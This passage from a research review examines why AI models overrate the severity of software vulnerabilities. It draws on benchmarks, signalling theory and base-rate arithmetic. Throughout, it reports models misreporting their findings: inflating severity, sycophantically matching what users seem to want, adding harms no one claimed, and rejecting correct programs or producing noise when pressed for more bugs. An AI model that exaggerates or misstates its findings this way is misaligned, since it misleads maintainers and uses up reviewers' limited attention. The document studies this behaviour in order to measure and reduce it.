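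Missing facts alone would make some ratings too high and others too low. For missing facts to inflate ratings overall, models must also tend to assume the worst about what is missing. Feng and colleagues found signs of this in the models' reasoning, which often described a report as incomplete before the model gave it a higher score. They point out that one plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires ruling out anything worse, and reports rarely contain enough information to do that. When the prompt included one example report, none of the eight models correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

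Assuming the worst is sometimes reasonable. CVSS's user guide tells assessors to consider a "reasonable worst case" for flaws in library code, since they can't know which programs will call it. Feng and colleagues let two newer Claude models mark CVSS questions as undetermined. In all three library reports they saw, both models marked where the attack comes from and what privileges it needs as undetermined. A rating may look inflated partly because the format has no option for "unknown".

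People who use AI to search for vulnerabilities say it has trouble with context. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that models' severity ratings were typically too high, judging by feedback from maintainers. They say models inflate the ratings when they can't see every protection elsewhere in the system. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, calls AI "still weak at understanding security context".

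If this explanation is right, ratings should improve when the model is given the project's threat model. The blog post *not a security issue* (2026) describes an informal test from May 2026 that fits this prediction. AI scanners read curl's disclosure policy, which lists excluded bugs, and applied it. One scanner found that curl could run out of memory for nested function calls, and confirmed it with a 150,000-line configuration file. It noted that an attacker would need to control the user's configuration or command line, so it filed the problem as an ordinary bug. The author saw less noise than in similar runs on projects without a written policy, though this may also be because curl is unusually well tested.

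OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports a larger effect. The tool builds a threat model for each project that users can edit. During its beta, the rate of findings with overstated severity fell by more than 90%, and false positives fell by more than 50%. OpenAI changed other parts of the tool over the same period, so the threat model may not account for all of the improvement.

Giving models more code helps less reliably. Galea Curmi and Wilde kept the same detailed prompt and added a map of how functions call each other and where data flows. The share of false reports fell from 6.5% to 5.3% for GPT-5.5, but rose from 11.2% to 18.3% for Composer-2.5 and from 20.8% to 32.9% for Gemma-4-31B. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), adding the functions that call a piece of C code or are called by it lowered the accuracy of GPT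 models by up to 25%, while the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash held steady. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) attributes only 14.6% of false positives to missing code from other functions.

These three studies are evidence against the idea that more context of any kind will help. They don't directly test the more specific claim that models overrate findings because they lack particular facts, since they measured validity rather than severity, and a call map doesn't show which attackers a project's maintainers worry about. If ratings stayed high after a model had the relevant facts about attackers, defaults and protections, that would be evidence against the more specific claim.

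### Imitation

Models first learn to write by predicting text, and public text about software flaws overrepresents the serious ones. A critical vulnerability gets an advisory, news coverage and perhaps a conference talk, while a harmless bug may get one line in a change log. People who write bounty reports also have reason to stress the harm a flaw could lead to. A model trained on this text may imitate it, and so be likely to give a high rating once it starts describing a vulnerability.

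Some habits in how models write seem to be borrowed. According to *not a security issue*, scanners constantly report differences between documentation and code, apparently because they have learned that kind of finding as a template. Django, a web framework, asks reporters to leave out severity assessments and long background sections. The author thinks this list fairly describes what models write by default.

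New training data may make severity inflation worse. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that 54 of 55 CVE entries from one GitHub repository described flaws that AI had invented. The fake entries still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one got the maximum severity score of 10. A future model could learn from these entries as if they were real.

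The imitation explanation predicts that a model will overrate severity before any preference training, and that training on a fair sample of mild bugs will reduce the problem. One result in Feng and colleagues' study is slight evidence against this explanation. They trained a simple word-counting program on public bounty reports and their severity scores, and its ratings didn't drift upwards. It rated most reports medium and never correctly identified a critical one. But such a program learns an average and doesn't imitate prose, and its training scores came from bounty platforms, whereas a language model also learns from the reporters' claims. Fine-tuning a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same kind of data raised the share of severity levels it got right from 37% to 47%. The problem may therefore come less from training on bounty reports than from training on them without reliable scores.

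### Human incentives

People who submit AI-generated reports gain from high ratings through larger bounties and better treatment from maintainers. Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, explains in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers traditionally owe vulnerability reporters a quick reply, regular updates and public credit, none of which they owe to someone who reports an ordinary bug. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes people deliberately using models to inflate minor issues and produce reports in bulk.

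Even if a submitter doesn't exaggerate, sending in only the findings a model rates high makes balanced ratings look inflated to the maintainer, just as checking only those findings would.

The evidence so far is mostly against incentives being the main cause of inflation. If they were, raw model output would be better calibrated than the reports people submit, and inflation would fade when nobody stood to gain. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran their own scans and still got overstated ratings. The severity ratings Claude Mythos gave in Anthropic's own searches also did not hold up under review, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic has its own reasons to want impressive findings, but no outside submitter was seeking a bounty.

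In Feng and colleagues' case of the missing password check for changing an account's email address, Claude Opus 5.5 also exaggerated on its own. It reasoned that an attacker who changed the address could reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers reorganized the report to separate claims from observed effects, the score fell to 4.2.

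The curl project ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026. Stenberg's slides show that reports kept coming and that their quality improved. However, models were also improving in those months, and reporters could still get credit, so the outcome is weak evidence of how money affects severity ratings.

### Where the predictions part

Missing context has the most direct support as an explanation. Researchers have seen models notice a gap in context and then raise the score, and ratings improved in two cases where a tool had a threat model, though neither case was a controlled experiment. The evidence that preference training can produce sycophancy is stronger, but the link from sycophancy to severity ratings is inferred. The claim that models overrate findings because training rewards them for finding problems is also an inference, based on how developers could score models and not on a measured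 effect on ratings. Imitation is mostly conjecture. People who submit findings clearly have an incentive to exaggerate, but models also overrate severity when no submitter is involved.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the finding fixed and changing one thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for the rating.

| Explanation | Neutral request instead of a request for serious bugs | Threat model and default settings supplied | Nobody gains from a high rating |
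|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for finding | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Sycophancy | Lower | Lower if the text suggests mild bugs are unwelcome | Little change |
| Missing context | Little change | Closer to the reference rating, up or down | Little change |
| Imitation | Lower only if the request reads less like an advisory | Little change | Little change |
| Human incentives | Little change | Little change | Lower |

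A model could overrate its findings because it was rewarded for finding bugs or because it imitates its training data, and the results look much alike. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test the same model before and after training it to find bugs.

The threat-model test also doesn't fully separate missing context from sycophancy. curl's policy gives a scanner facts about the project, but it also shows that the maintainers don't want certain reports, so a sycophantic model would rate those findings lower too. A better test would include facts that make some bugs more severe, such as that a program opens files from strangers by default. If missing context is the cause, the ratings for those bugs should go up, even if the rest of the document discourages security reports.

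## What theory says inflated ratings do to a reviewer's time

Suppose a model produces 1,000 findings, 50 of them severe, and a reviewer has time to check 100. If the model labels exactly those 50 "high", the reviewer checks them first and has half the time left over. If the model labels 300 findings "high", including the 50, and the reviewer checks 100 of the 300 at random, those 100 will include about 17 severe findings on average (100 × 50 / 300). With no labels, a random 100 of the 1,000 findings would include about 5.

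Even badly inflated labels therefore help the reviewer somewhat, and mild inflation does no harm. If the model had labelled 100 findings "high", twice as many as it should, the reviewer could still have checked every one. The reviewer starts to miss severe findings when the "high" group becomes too large to check in the time available. After that, doubling the size of the group halves the number of severe findings the reviewer reaches. The reviewer reaches about 33 if the model labels 150 findings "high", 17 if it labels 300 and 8 if it labels 600.

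The example assumes that the model never rates a severe finding low and that nothing in the reports helps the reviewer choose among the 300. An experienced reviewer who skimmed the reports would probably choose better than at random, but skimming 300 reports also takes time.

### When inflation does no harm

Adding the same amount to every severity rating keeps findings in the right order, except among those that reach the top of the scale. If a model adds 1.5 points to every CVSS score, findings that should score 8.5 or more all score 10, and the reviewer loses only the distinctions among them.

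On a four-level scale, critical findings can't be rated any higher, so inflated high findings end up in the same category. Suppose the 1,000 findings consist of 10 critical, 40 high, 150 medium and 800 low, and the model rates each one a level too high where it can. It then reports 50 critical, 150 high and 800 medium. A reviewer with time for 100 checks still reaches all 50 findings that are truly critical or high. A reviewer with time for only 20 would reach about 4 of the 10 truly critical ones, compared with all 10 if the labels were accurate.

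Inflation can also do harm even when it leaves the ranking of findings unchanged, because some rules, such as curl's on secrecy and Anthropic's on disclosure deadlines, depend on the severity label itself. In the example, the number of findings that trigger such rules rises from 50 to 200. The team could raise the trigger to "critical", but it would have to know that the model overrates every finding by exactly one level.

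### Rare problems and false alarms

How much a "high" label tells a reviewer depends on how common severe problems are. The standard demonstration comes from intrusion detection, the automatic search of computer records for signs of an attack. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagines a small network that produces 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two attacks, each of which leaves traces in ten records. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

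r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the proportion of records that belong to an attack (here 0.00002), d is the chance that such a record sets off an alarm, and f is the chance that a harmless record does.

Even if the detector catches every attack, only about 2% of its alarms are real when the false alarm rate, f, is 1 in 1,000. Lowering f to 1 in 100,000 raises that share to 66%. Missed attacks affect the share much less. If the detector catches only 70% of attacks and f stays at 1 in 100,000, the share falls from 66% to 58%.

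Severe bugs are not usually that rare among findings, but the same formula applies. In the queue of 1,000, the model labeled all 50 severe findings "high", along with 250 of the other 950, so d is 100% and f is about 26%. This means 17% of its "high" labels were correct. The same model's "high" labels would be correct 49% of the time on a project where 200 of every 1,000 findings are severe, and about 4% of the time on a well-tested project with 10 severe findings per 1,000.

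A downgrade rate therefore reflects the project as well as the model. It tends to rise as maintainers fix their worst bugs, even if the model's judgement stays the same. Comparing two models by their downgrade rates is fair only if both searched similar code.

### How readers discount

People who receive many exaggerated reports learn to discount them. Economists study this with models in which a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on the sender's report. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send. They found that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will, in effect, report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

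Suppose, for example, that a bug's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The maintainer wants a response that matches the true severity, and the submitter always wants a response one point stronger. Each is worse off the further the response is from the one they want. The most informative outcome has only two messages, "below 3" and "above 3", and the maintainer responds as if the severity were 1.5 or 6.5, the middle of each range. A submitter with a bug at exactly 3 wants a response of 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. Submitters with milder bugs prefer the lower message, and those with worse bugs prefer the higher one. With more than two messages, some submitters would do better by claiming the next range up, so the maintainer could no longer rely on what they said. If the submitter wants a response at least 2.5 points too strong, the messages carry no information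 at all.

The maintainer in this example isn't fooled, because the responses are right on average. Discounting the ratings prevents overreaction, but it can't recover lost detail, such as the difference between a 4 and a 9. If both sides wanted the same response, the submitter could report the exact severity and the maintainer could rely on it, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain.

Cheap-talk models explain vague messages better than they explain exaggerated ones, because when senders can say anything without penalty, any word can stand for any range of values. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) explain exaggeration by adding either a cost of lying or some readers who take messages literally. Senders then overstate, experienced readers infer the truth, and credulous readers end up with false beliefs. But experienced readers can recover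 the full truth only if the scale has no upper limit, because each sender has to claim more than senders with lower true values.

Severity scales have an upper limit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that on such a scale, the senders with the most to report all make the highest claim. This happens even when senders have strong reasons not to lie, and more of them do it as those reasons weaken. Readers can still interpret the lower claims, but they can't distinguish among the findings rated highest, where a reviewer with little time most needs to.

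In Kartik's model, exaggeration also hurts honest senders, because readers expect it and take an accurate description to mean something milder. A well-calibrated AI model might have the same problem if its findings arrive among inflated ones, with maintainers subtracting a level from correct ratings.

These theories concern senders who plan around the reader's reaction, which describes a bounty hunter fairly well but poorly describes a model that rates a bug critical because it lacks access to the default settings. Their account of readers applies better to the model's ratings, since a reader can correct for any consistent exaggeration, whatever its cause, as long as different severities still get different labels.

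### What a report used to cost

Some signals are believable because they take effort to produce. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of job-market signalling, employers can't observe ability directly, but able people find a degree easier to earn. Employers can then use a degree to identify them, even if it teaches nothing useful. In 2026 a security researcher applied this theory to vulnerability reports, arguing that AI has made a confident, detailed report almost effortless to produce, while getting its severity and scope right still takes work. On this view, maintainers can no longer tell careful reporters from those who exaggerate.

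The argument can explain severity inflation only if there was once a signal that took effort to produce, and took more effort for a mild bug than for a severe one. The severity label doesn't qualify, because typing "critical" never took any effort, so labels were cheap talk long before AI.

A detailed write-up is a better candidate. It used to take hours, though less for someone who understood the code, and AI can now produce one quickly. But the effort mostly separated people who understood the code from people who didn't, which is evidence about whether a bug is real. A skilled researcher could always write an equally polished report about a trivial bug. AI has therefore weakened the write-up mainly as a signal of validity, and to a lesser extent as a signal of severity.

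A working exploit comes closest to a costly signal of severity. Suppose a submitter would spend up to ten hours to have a bug treated as severe, and an exploit takes four hours to write for a severe bug and forty for a mild one. Only submitters with severe bugs will write exploits. If AI cuts both times by nine tenths, an exploit for a mild bug takes four hours, which is within the ten-hour limit, so everyone will write one. Exploits then no longer distinguish severe bugs from mild ones, even though a mild bug still takes ten times as much work.

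Maintainers can respond by asking for stronger evidence, such as an exploit that works against the program's default settings. For many mild bugs, no such exploit is possible. In those cases AI helps maintainers, because honest submitters can now produce the proof more easily and exaggerators still can't produce it. The signalling argument therefore holds for polished reports, which have lost much of their value as evidence, but it applies less well to demonstrations that maintainers can run themselves under realistic conditions.

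### Mixed queues

Discounting also requires the reader to know how much a source exaggerates. Kartik assumes that the receiver knows this, along with everything else about the situation except the truth the sender is reporting. Maintainers often know much less. The reports they receive may come from several models, run with different prompts by different people who may not disclose which model or prompt they used.

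Suppose the 1,000 findings came from two tools, each supplying 500, of which 25 were severe. Tool A labels only its 25 severe findings "high". Tool B labels 275 "high", including its 25 severe ones. Tool A's "high" labels are always right, while tool B's are right 9% of the time. A reviewer who can't tell the tools apart sees 300 "high" labels that are right 17% of the time. If the reviewer applies that figure to every label, they will trust tool A far too little and tool B nearly twice as much as they should, and no other single discount would be right for both.

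If each finding were labeled with the tool that produced it, the reviewer could check tool A's 25 first and spend the other 75 checks on tool B's, reaching another 7 or so severe findings. The reviewer would then reach 32 severe findings in total, compared with 17 when the source is hidden, without any change to the ratings.

A mixed queue also rewards exaggeration. With random picks, about 8 of the 100 checks go to tool A and 92 to tool B. If tool A also labelled 275 findings "high", it would get 50 checks, but the reviewer would reach only 9 severe findings overall, about half as many as before. The reviewer would check only 4 or 5 of tool A's own severe findings, down from 8. Inflating ratings therefore helps someone who wants as many of their reports read as possible, but hurts someone who wants the severe problems fixed.

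*Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) shows that a receiver can sometimes do better when unsure whether the sender knows the truth. But this result concerns senders who may be uninformed, not informed senders who exaggerate by unknown amounts.

### The case for over-warning

The best argument for frequent warnings is that a missed danger can cost far more than a false alarm. Let p be the chance that a finding is severe, C_false the cost of checking it for nothing, and C_miss the cost of ignoring it if it is severe. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

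p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this reasoning to explain why healthy bodies produce so much needless panic, pain and coughing. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. If fleeing burns 100 calories and an attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse gets this threshold by dividing 100 by 10,000, because the animal burns the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion. A noise right at the threshold will be a false alarm 99 times out of 100, and fleeing is still the right choice.

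Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms. That figure is too high, because many noises above the threshold are much more likely to be lions than a noise right at the threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, do the same kind of calculation for weather warnings. If forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, warning whenever the probability exceeds 1% makes about half of all warnings false.

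The smoke detector principle justifies raising an alarm at low odds, but not misstating those odds. A model can flag a possible login flaw that has a 1% chance of being severe and report the 1%. Roulston and Smith point out that forecasters who issue plain warnings make assumptions about what their users stand to lose. A bank and a hobby project should act at different probabilities, and both can do so if the report states the probability. False alarms may also undermine stated probabilities less than flat recommendations, as they did in a laboratory game reported in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018).

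### A fixed budget of attention

The animal in the example can flee from every noise, but a reviewer with time for only 100 checks can't check everything. Each false alarm uses up one of those checks, so the reviewer misses whatever they would have found by checking something else.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 findings each have a 60% chance of being severe, 250 have an 8% chance, and the rest have almost none. That again makes 50 severe findings on average. With a threshold of 1%, the model flags 300 findings, and the reviewer has time to check 100 of them. If the model labels them all "high", the reviewer reaches about 17 severe ones. If it gives each finding's chance of being severe, the reviewer checks the 50 likeliest and then 50 from the 8% group, and reaches about 34.

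A reviewer who has used up all 100 checks has left unread some findings with an 8% chance of being severe. If missing a severe finding does 100 units of harm, the time for one more check is worth 8 units, even if the effort of checking counts as only 1. Every check uses that time whether or not the finding is severe, so Nesse's version of the formula applies, and the threshold is 8/100, or 8%. If a miss does twice as much harm, the time is worth 16 units and the threshold is 16/200, which is still 8%. Once the reviewer's time has run out, the threshold depends on what else is in the queue, and the serious harm from a miss is no longer a reason to check more.

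| Findings the reviewer can check | Lowest chance worth checking | Severe findings reached if the model states chances | Severe findings reached if all 300 are "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 15 | 4 |
| 100 | 8% | 34 | 17 |
| 200 | 8% | 42 | 33 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 | 50 |

The smoke detector threshold is correct in the last row, where the reviewer has time to check everything the model flags. The less time the reviewer has, the more it matters that the model distinguishes likely problems from unlikely ones.

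The table is based on the assumption that every miss does the same harm. If the harm differs, the reviewer should rank findings by the chance of a flaw multiplied by the harm it would do. A 2% chance of a flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm (20 on average) comes before a 50% chance of one that would do 30 (15 on average). An unlikely but disastrous flaw can still deserve a check, depending on how it ranks against the other findings in the queue.

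Biologists have found a similar limit to the principle in its original setting. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) modelled an animal that repeatedly decides whether to flee and uses energy each time it does. The usual theory predicts that animals should flee more readily when predators are common, but in this model they should often flee less readily, because an animal that keeps fleeing will starve. Likewise, if the number of findings with a 60% chance rose from 50 to 100, a reviewer with time for 100 checks should stop checking the 8% group. The comparison is loose, since a reviewer gets new time every day and the animal's losses carry over.

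Limited attention also makes better sorting more valuable. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* models an animal that can make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. In the model, how far the animal should lean towards raising the alarm depends on the difference between the harm each error does, and how much effort it should put into telling danger from safety depends on the sum. A full queue makes false alarms harmful as well as misses, so there is less reason to lean towards alarm and more reason to improve sorting.

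False alarms may also reduce the attention people are willing to give. Roulston and Smith explore this using the fable of the boy who cried wolf. They estimate that a false alarm costs six villagers an hour each at $10, while a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. By the standard reasoning, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance is above 60/600, or 10%. But suppose the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold, so that warnings issued at 1% get a 1% response. If responding is cheap and forecast probabilities are spread evenly, the share of losses that warnings prevent is

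threshold × (1 − threshold²)

This is highest at a threshold of about 58%, where warnings prevent 38% of losses. At a threshold of 1% they prevent only 1%.

The 58% figure depends heavily on how users are assumed to respond to warnings. With more tolerant users and a response that costs 1% of the possible loss, Roulston and Smith put the best threshold at about 30%. If users are very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people seldom get a warning they would act on. Roulston and Smith chose these response curves for illustration and describe the real relationship as poorly understood, so estimating the size of the effect requires measuring how people respond.

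## Controlled tests of how models flag and rate problems

The time a reviewer loses depends on how often models flag problems that don't exist and how far their severity ratings are skewed. Researchers can measure both by testing models on programs or vulnerabilities for which the right answer is already known. However, many of these tests only require the model to decide whether a problem exists. Those that require a severity rating often report the model's accuracy without showing whether its wrong ratings were too high or too low.

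### Correct programs judged defective

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models read the task description and one of the programs, then judged whether the program met the description without being able to run any code. One prompt asked only for yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

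The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

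Asking for an explanation had mixed effects on its own, and two of the models rejected slightly fewer correct programs when asked for one. But on all three sets of tasks, every model rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest.

The request itself seems to have changed the models' answers. Writing the explanations probably did not lead the models to find fault, because the longest prompt required a yes or no answer before the explanation. The request may have implied that something needed fixing, or a model that has learned to be thorough may be more likely to give the answer that lets it complete all three steps.

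The longer prompts did catch a few more bugs. GPT-4o accepted 4 buggy HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt and none with the longest, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

Half the programs in the test were buggy, so the models' rejections were right more often than they would be if bugs were rarer. If only 10% were buggy and GPT-4o made errors at the same rates, 29% of its rejections would be right with the shortest prompt and 13% with the longest, compared with 10% if it rejected every program.

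Jin and Chen grouped 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections according to their main complaint. Almost half (48%) were about supposed faults in the program's logic, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Few were about style or speed. The programs were short and self-contained, so missing project context can't explain the errors.

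Even when the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations were a poor guide to the cause. They described the symptom, such as a wrong output, more than 90% of the time, but named the right kind of bug only 38–75% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. A developer who trusted the explanation might therefore look for the cause in the wrong place. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the explanations matched the actual bugs.

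### A filter that tests the proposed fix

A model that rejects a program and supplies a corrected version has made a claim that a computer can check. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on further tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

- If the original passes and the fix behaves identically, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to yes.
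- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has broken a working program, and the filter again changes the verdict to yes.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. The rejection stands if that settles nothing.

Averaged over the five models, the filter cut wrong rejections from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on a second set of tasks, and from 51% to 24% on the third. The share of buggy programs that the models accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

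This is a large improvement, but the filter had access to the benchmark's tests, which exist to separate correct programs from buggy ones. A team that already had such tests would have little need for the model's opinion. A harder trial would give the filter only the tests that GPT-4o wrote. The method also requires a runnable fix and a clear idea of what the program should do, which a vague warning about a large system may not provide.

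Newer models may produce fewer false positives. Saher (2026), in *AI-Assisted Code Review and Quality Assurance*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95 vulnerable and 95 safe Java samples from a test suite published by NIST. The models found 79 and 85 of the vulnerable samples, respectively, and neither flagged the weakness under test in any safe sample. With only 95 safe samples, however, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which would produce many false flags in a large project. Saher also notes that the safe samples contain explicit protections, which make them easier to recognise as safe than ordinary code. The models also had to look for known types of weakness, a narrower task than deciding whether a program does everything in its description.

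### Pressing a reviewer to find more bugs

Yes-or-no tests require a verdict on each program, whereas a review tool can write any number of comments. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a review agent on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. They took bugs that people had reported and fixed in well-known open-source projects, and traced the faulty lines to the pull requests that had introduced them. The agent then read each pull request without being told what the bug was.

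One agent reviewed each of 174 pull requests in a single pass. The other also reviewed each one, but was then told to look for bugs it had missed and refine its comments. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified every comment as identifying the known bug, making some other valid suggestion, or noise, meaning it was wrong, irrelevant or trivial.

Pereira and colleagues report the results as rates. Converting these to approximate counts makes the trade-off easier to see.

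| Agent | Known bugs found | Other valid suggestions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 47 | 1,060 | 220 |
| GPT-5.2, pressed for more | 57 | 680 | 380 |
| GPT-5 mini, single pass | 32 | 650 | 230 |
| GPT-5 mini, pressed for more | 48 | 670 | 790 |

In a single pass, GPT-5.2 produced about 5 noise comments for every known bug it found. Pressing it for more added 10 bugs and about 160 noise comments, or 16 for each extra bug. The smaller model produced about 35 noise comments for each extra bug. The average noise per bug therefore understates how many noise comments a team must sort through to find the last few bugs.

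Whether this is worth it depends on how serious the bugs are. A team checking pacemaker software would presumably read 16 useless comments to find one more fault. Surprisingly, the pressed GPT-5.2 agent wrote fewer comments overall. It left out several hundred valid suggestions, so the known bugs made up a larger share of its comments (5.1%, up from 3.6%) even though the noise grew.

The test probably overstates noise somewhat. Each pull request had one known bug, and the judging model received a description of that bug, the files changed to fix it and the agent's comment. The judge might well have labeled a real but unreported bug as noise. The comparison also mixes two changes, since the pressed agent had both more rounds of work and an instruction to find what it had missed. Giving a single-pass agent the same instruction would show how much the wording matters by itself.

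A language model assigned CR-Bench's severity labels after reading each bug's description and fix. It rated 93% of the 174 bugs as medium or high severity. That share may be accurate, since people tend to report and fix the bugs that bother them, but the model may also have inflated the ratings. If it did, an agent that inflates severity in the same way would appear well calibrated. Only about 12 bugs have a low rating, too few to conclude much about how agents handle minor problems. CR-Bench uses severity to compare which bugs the agents found, not to check the agents' own ratings.

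### Scoring vulnerabilities with published ratings

Testing how models rate severity requires problems that someone has already rated, such as published vulnerabilities. Researchers have asked models to score thousands of these, and much of this work measures the size of the error. For example, *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o, after seeing 24 worked examples, had a mean absolute error of 0.61. Mean absolute error doesn't show whether scores were too high or too low, so this figure can't establish whether the model inflated severity.

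The largest of these tests, *From Description to Score*, gave six models the short public descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities. GPT-5 did best, answering 79% of the CVSS questions correctly, compared with 57% for a program that always gave the most common answer. The test reports no overall lean toward higher or lower scores, but several frequent errors would raise a score. The models often labeled local attacks as network attacks, and attacks that required a user to act as ones that didn't. For a simple attack that needs user action but no privileges, mistaking local for network adds about one point to the score.

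A habit of choosing the most common answer when unsure could explain these errors without any bias toward severity. "Network" is by far the most common answer to the question of where an attack comes from, so a model with this habit will overrate the exceptions. Most of the models also favoured the common answer on scope (whether damage crosses into another component), which can lower scores because that answer is the milder one.

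Asking several models for a second opinion would not help much, because they tend to be wrong about the same vulnerabilities. All six misjudged loss of availability for 28.7% of the vulnerabilities. Combining the six models' answers raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%.

Feng and colleagues measured the direction of rating errors and found that 45–91% of bounty reports were scored too high. This is the best controlled evidence that severity ratings run high. An excess of mild reports in the sample does not by itself explain the result. The agreed ratings put 43 of the 240 reports at critical, 77 at high, 94 at medium, 25 at low and one at no severity. Picking one of the four main levels at random would rate about 36% of these too high and 39% too low, so random error would lean slightly downwards.

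The excess was mostly in the middle of the scale. When the prompt included one example report, each model rated at most 10 reports low, although 25 belonged there. The models rated between 75 and 123 reports high, compared with the correct 77, and between 2 and 46 critical, compared with the correct 43. A reviewer who read only the critical findings would therefore not have had many extra reports to read, but one who read everything rated high or above might have.

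To find the source of the extra severity, Feng and colleagues examined the models' reasons for their scores on four reports. One described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files. Under the agreed rating, the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that an attacker who could overwrite files could go on to run code and then read data. Each step is plausible, but the report mentioned such consequences only as possibilities.

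Another error came from misreading the scoring rules. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The official answer is that scope stays unchanged despite the serious damage, because Word and those files fall under the same authority. All eight models said that scope changed, apparently treating the amount of damage as evidence that it had crossed a boundary. A newer model answered correctly, though it may have remembered the example from the specification.

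These cases fit the idea that models assume the worst when facts are missing, but four reports are too few to show how common each error is. The eight models are also old. Feng and colleagues tested newer ones only in the same kind of small case study, so it remains uncertain how strongly current models share this tendency.

Published scores have biases too. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) points out that one vulnerability can affect many products, and that its single public score often reflects the worst case. For its benchmark, security experts therefore rescore vulnerabilities for specific products. Scoring patterns also differ between organisations. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which language models learned these patterns and predicted individual organisations' scores with more than 70% accuracy. Some of the severity errors counted in a test may therefore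 occur because the model failed to guess which organisation's patterns the reference scores follow.

### Urgency and the bottom of the scale

A test can appear to show inflation simply because most of its correct answers are at the bottom of the scale. This is a problem for Al Haddad and colleagues' study of urgency, in which four models answered four questions about each vulnerability: whether attackers were already using it, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it would do, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. A fixed decision tree then turned the answers into one of four actions, from "track" (monitor the problem) to "act" (fix it immediately).

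The reference answers to the first three questions came from CISA. The researchers set the fourth themselves by describing the organisation as a power plant, a supermarket or a leisure centre. Even for the power plant, the most common correct action was "track", the least urgent option.

Al Haddad and colleagues found that three of their four models gave more overly urgent answers than correct ones. Choosing actions at random can produce a similar pattern. If 70% of the correct actions are at the lowest of four levels, 15% at the next, 10% at the third and 5% at the top, a program that picks at random will be too urgent 62.5% of the time, right 25% of the time and not urgent enough 12.5% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was also very low, with an unweighted kappa of 0.06 to 0.10 when the organisation was a power plant.

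Either way, an organisation that followed these models would rush to fix things that could wait. But lowering the answers by one level would help little if the models were close to guessing. The fourth model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was right more often than the others but also gave the most answers that were not urgent enough, so the balance between overrating and underrating urgency also depends on the model.

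Models could also do well on such tests by remembering published ratings. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, for a workshop at the NDSS security conference, February 2026) compared three of the models on 192 vulnerabilities published before their training data ended and 192 published afterwards. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher for the newer vulnerabilities (0.44) than for the older ones (0.39), although memory should have helped with the older ones.

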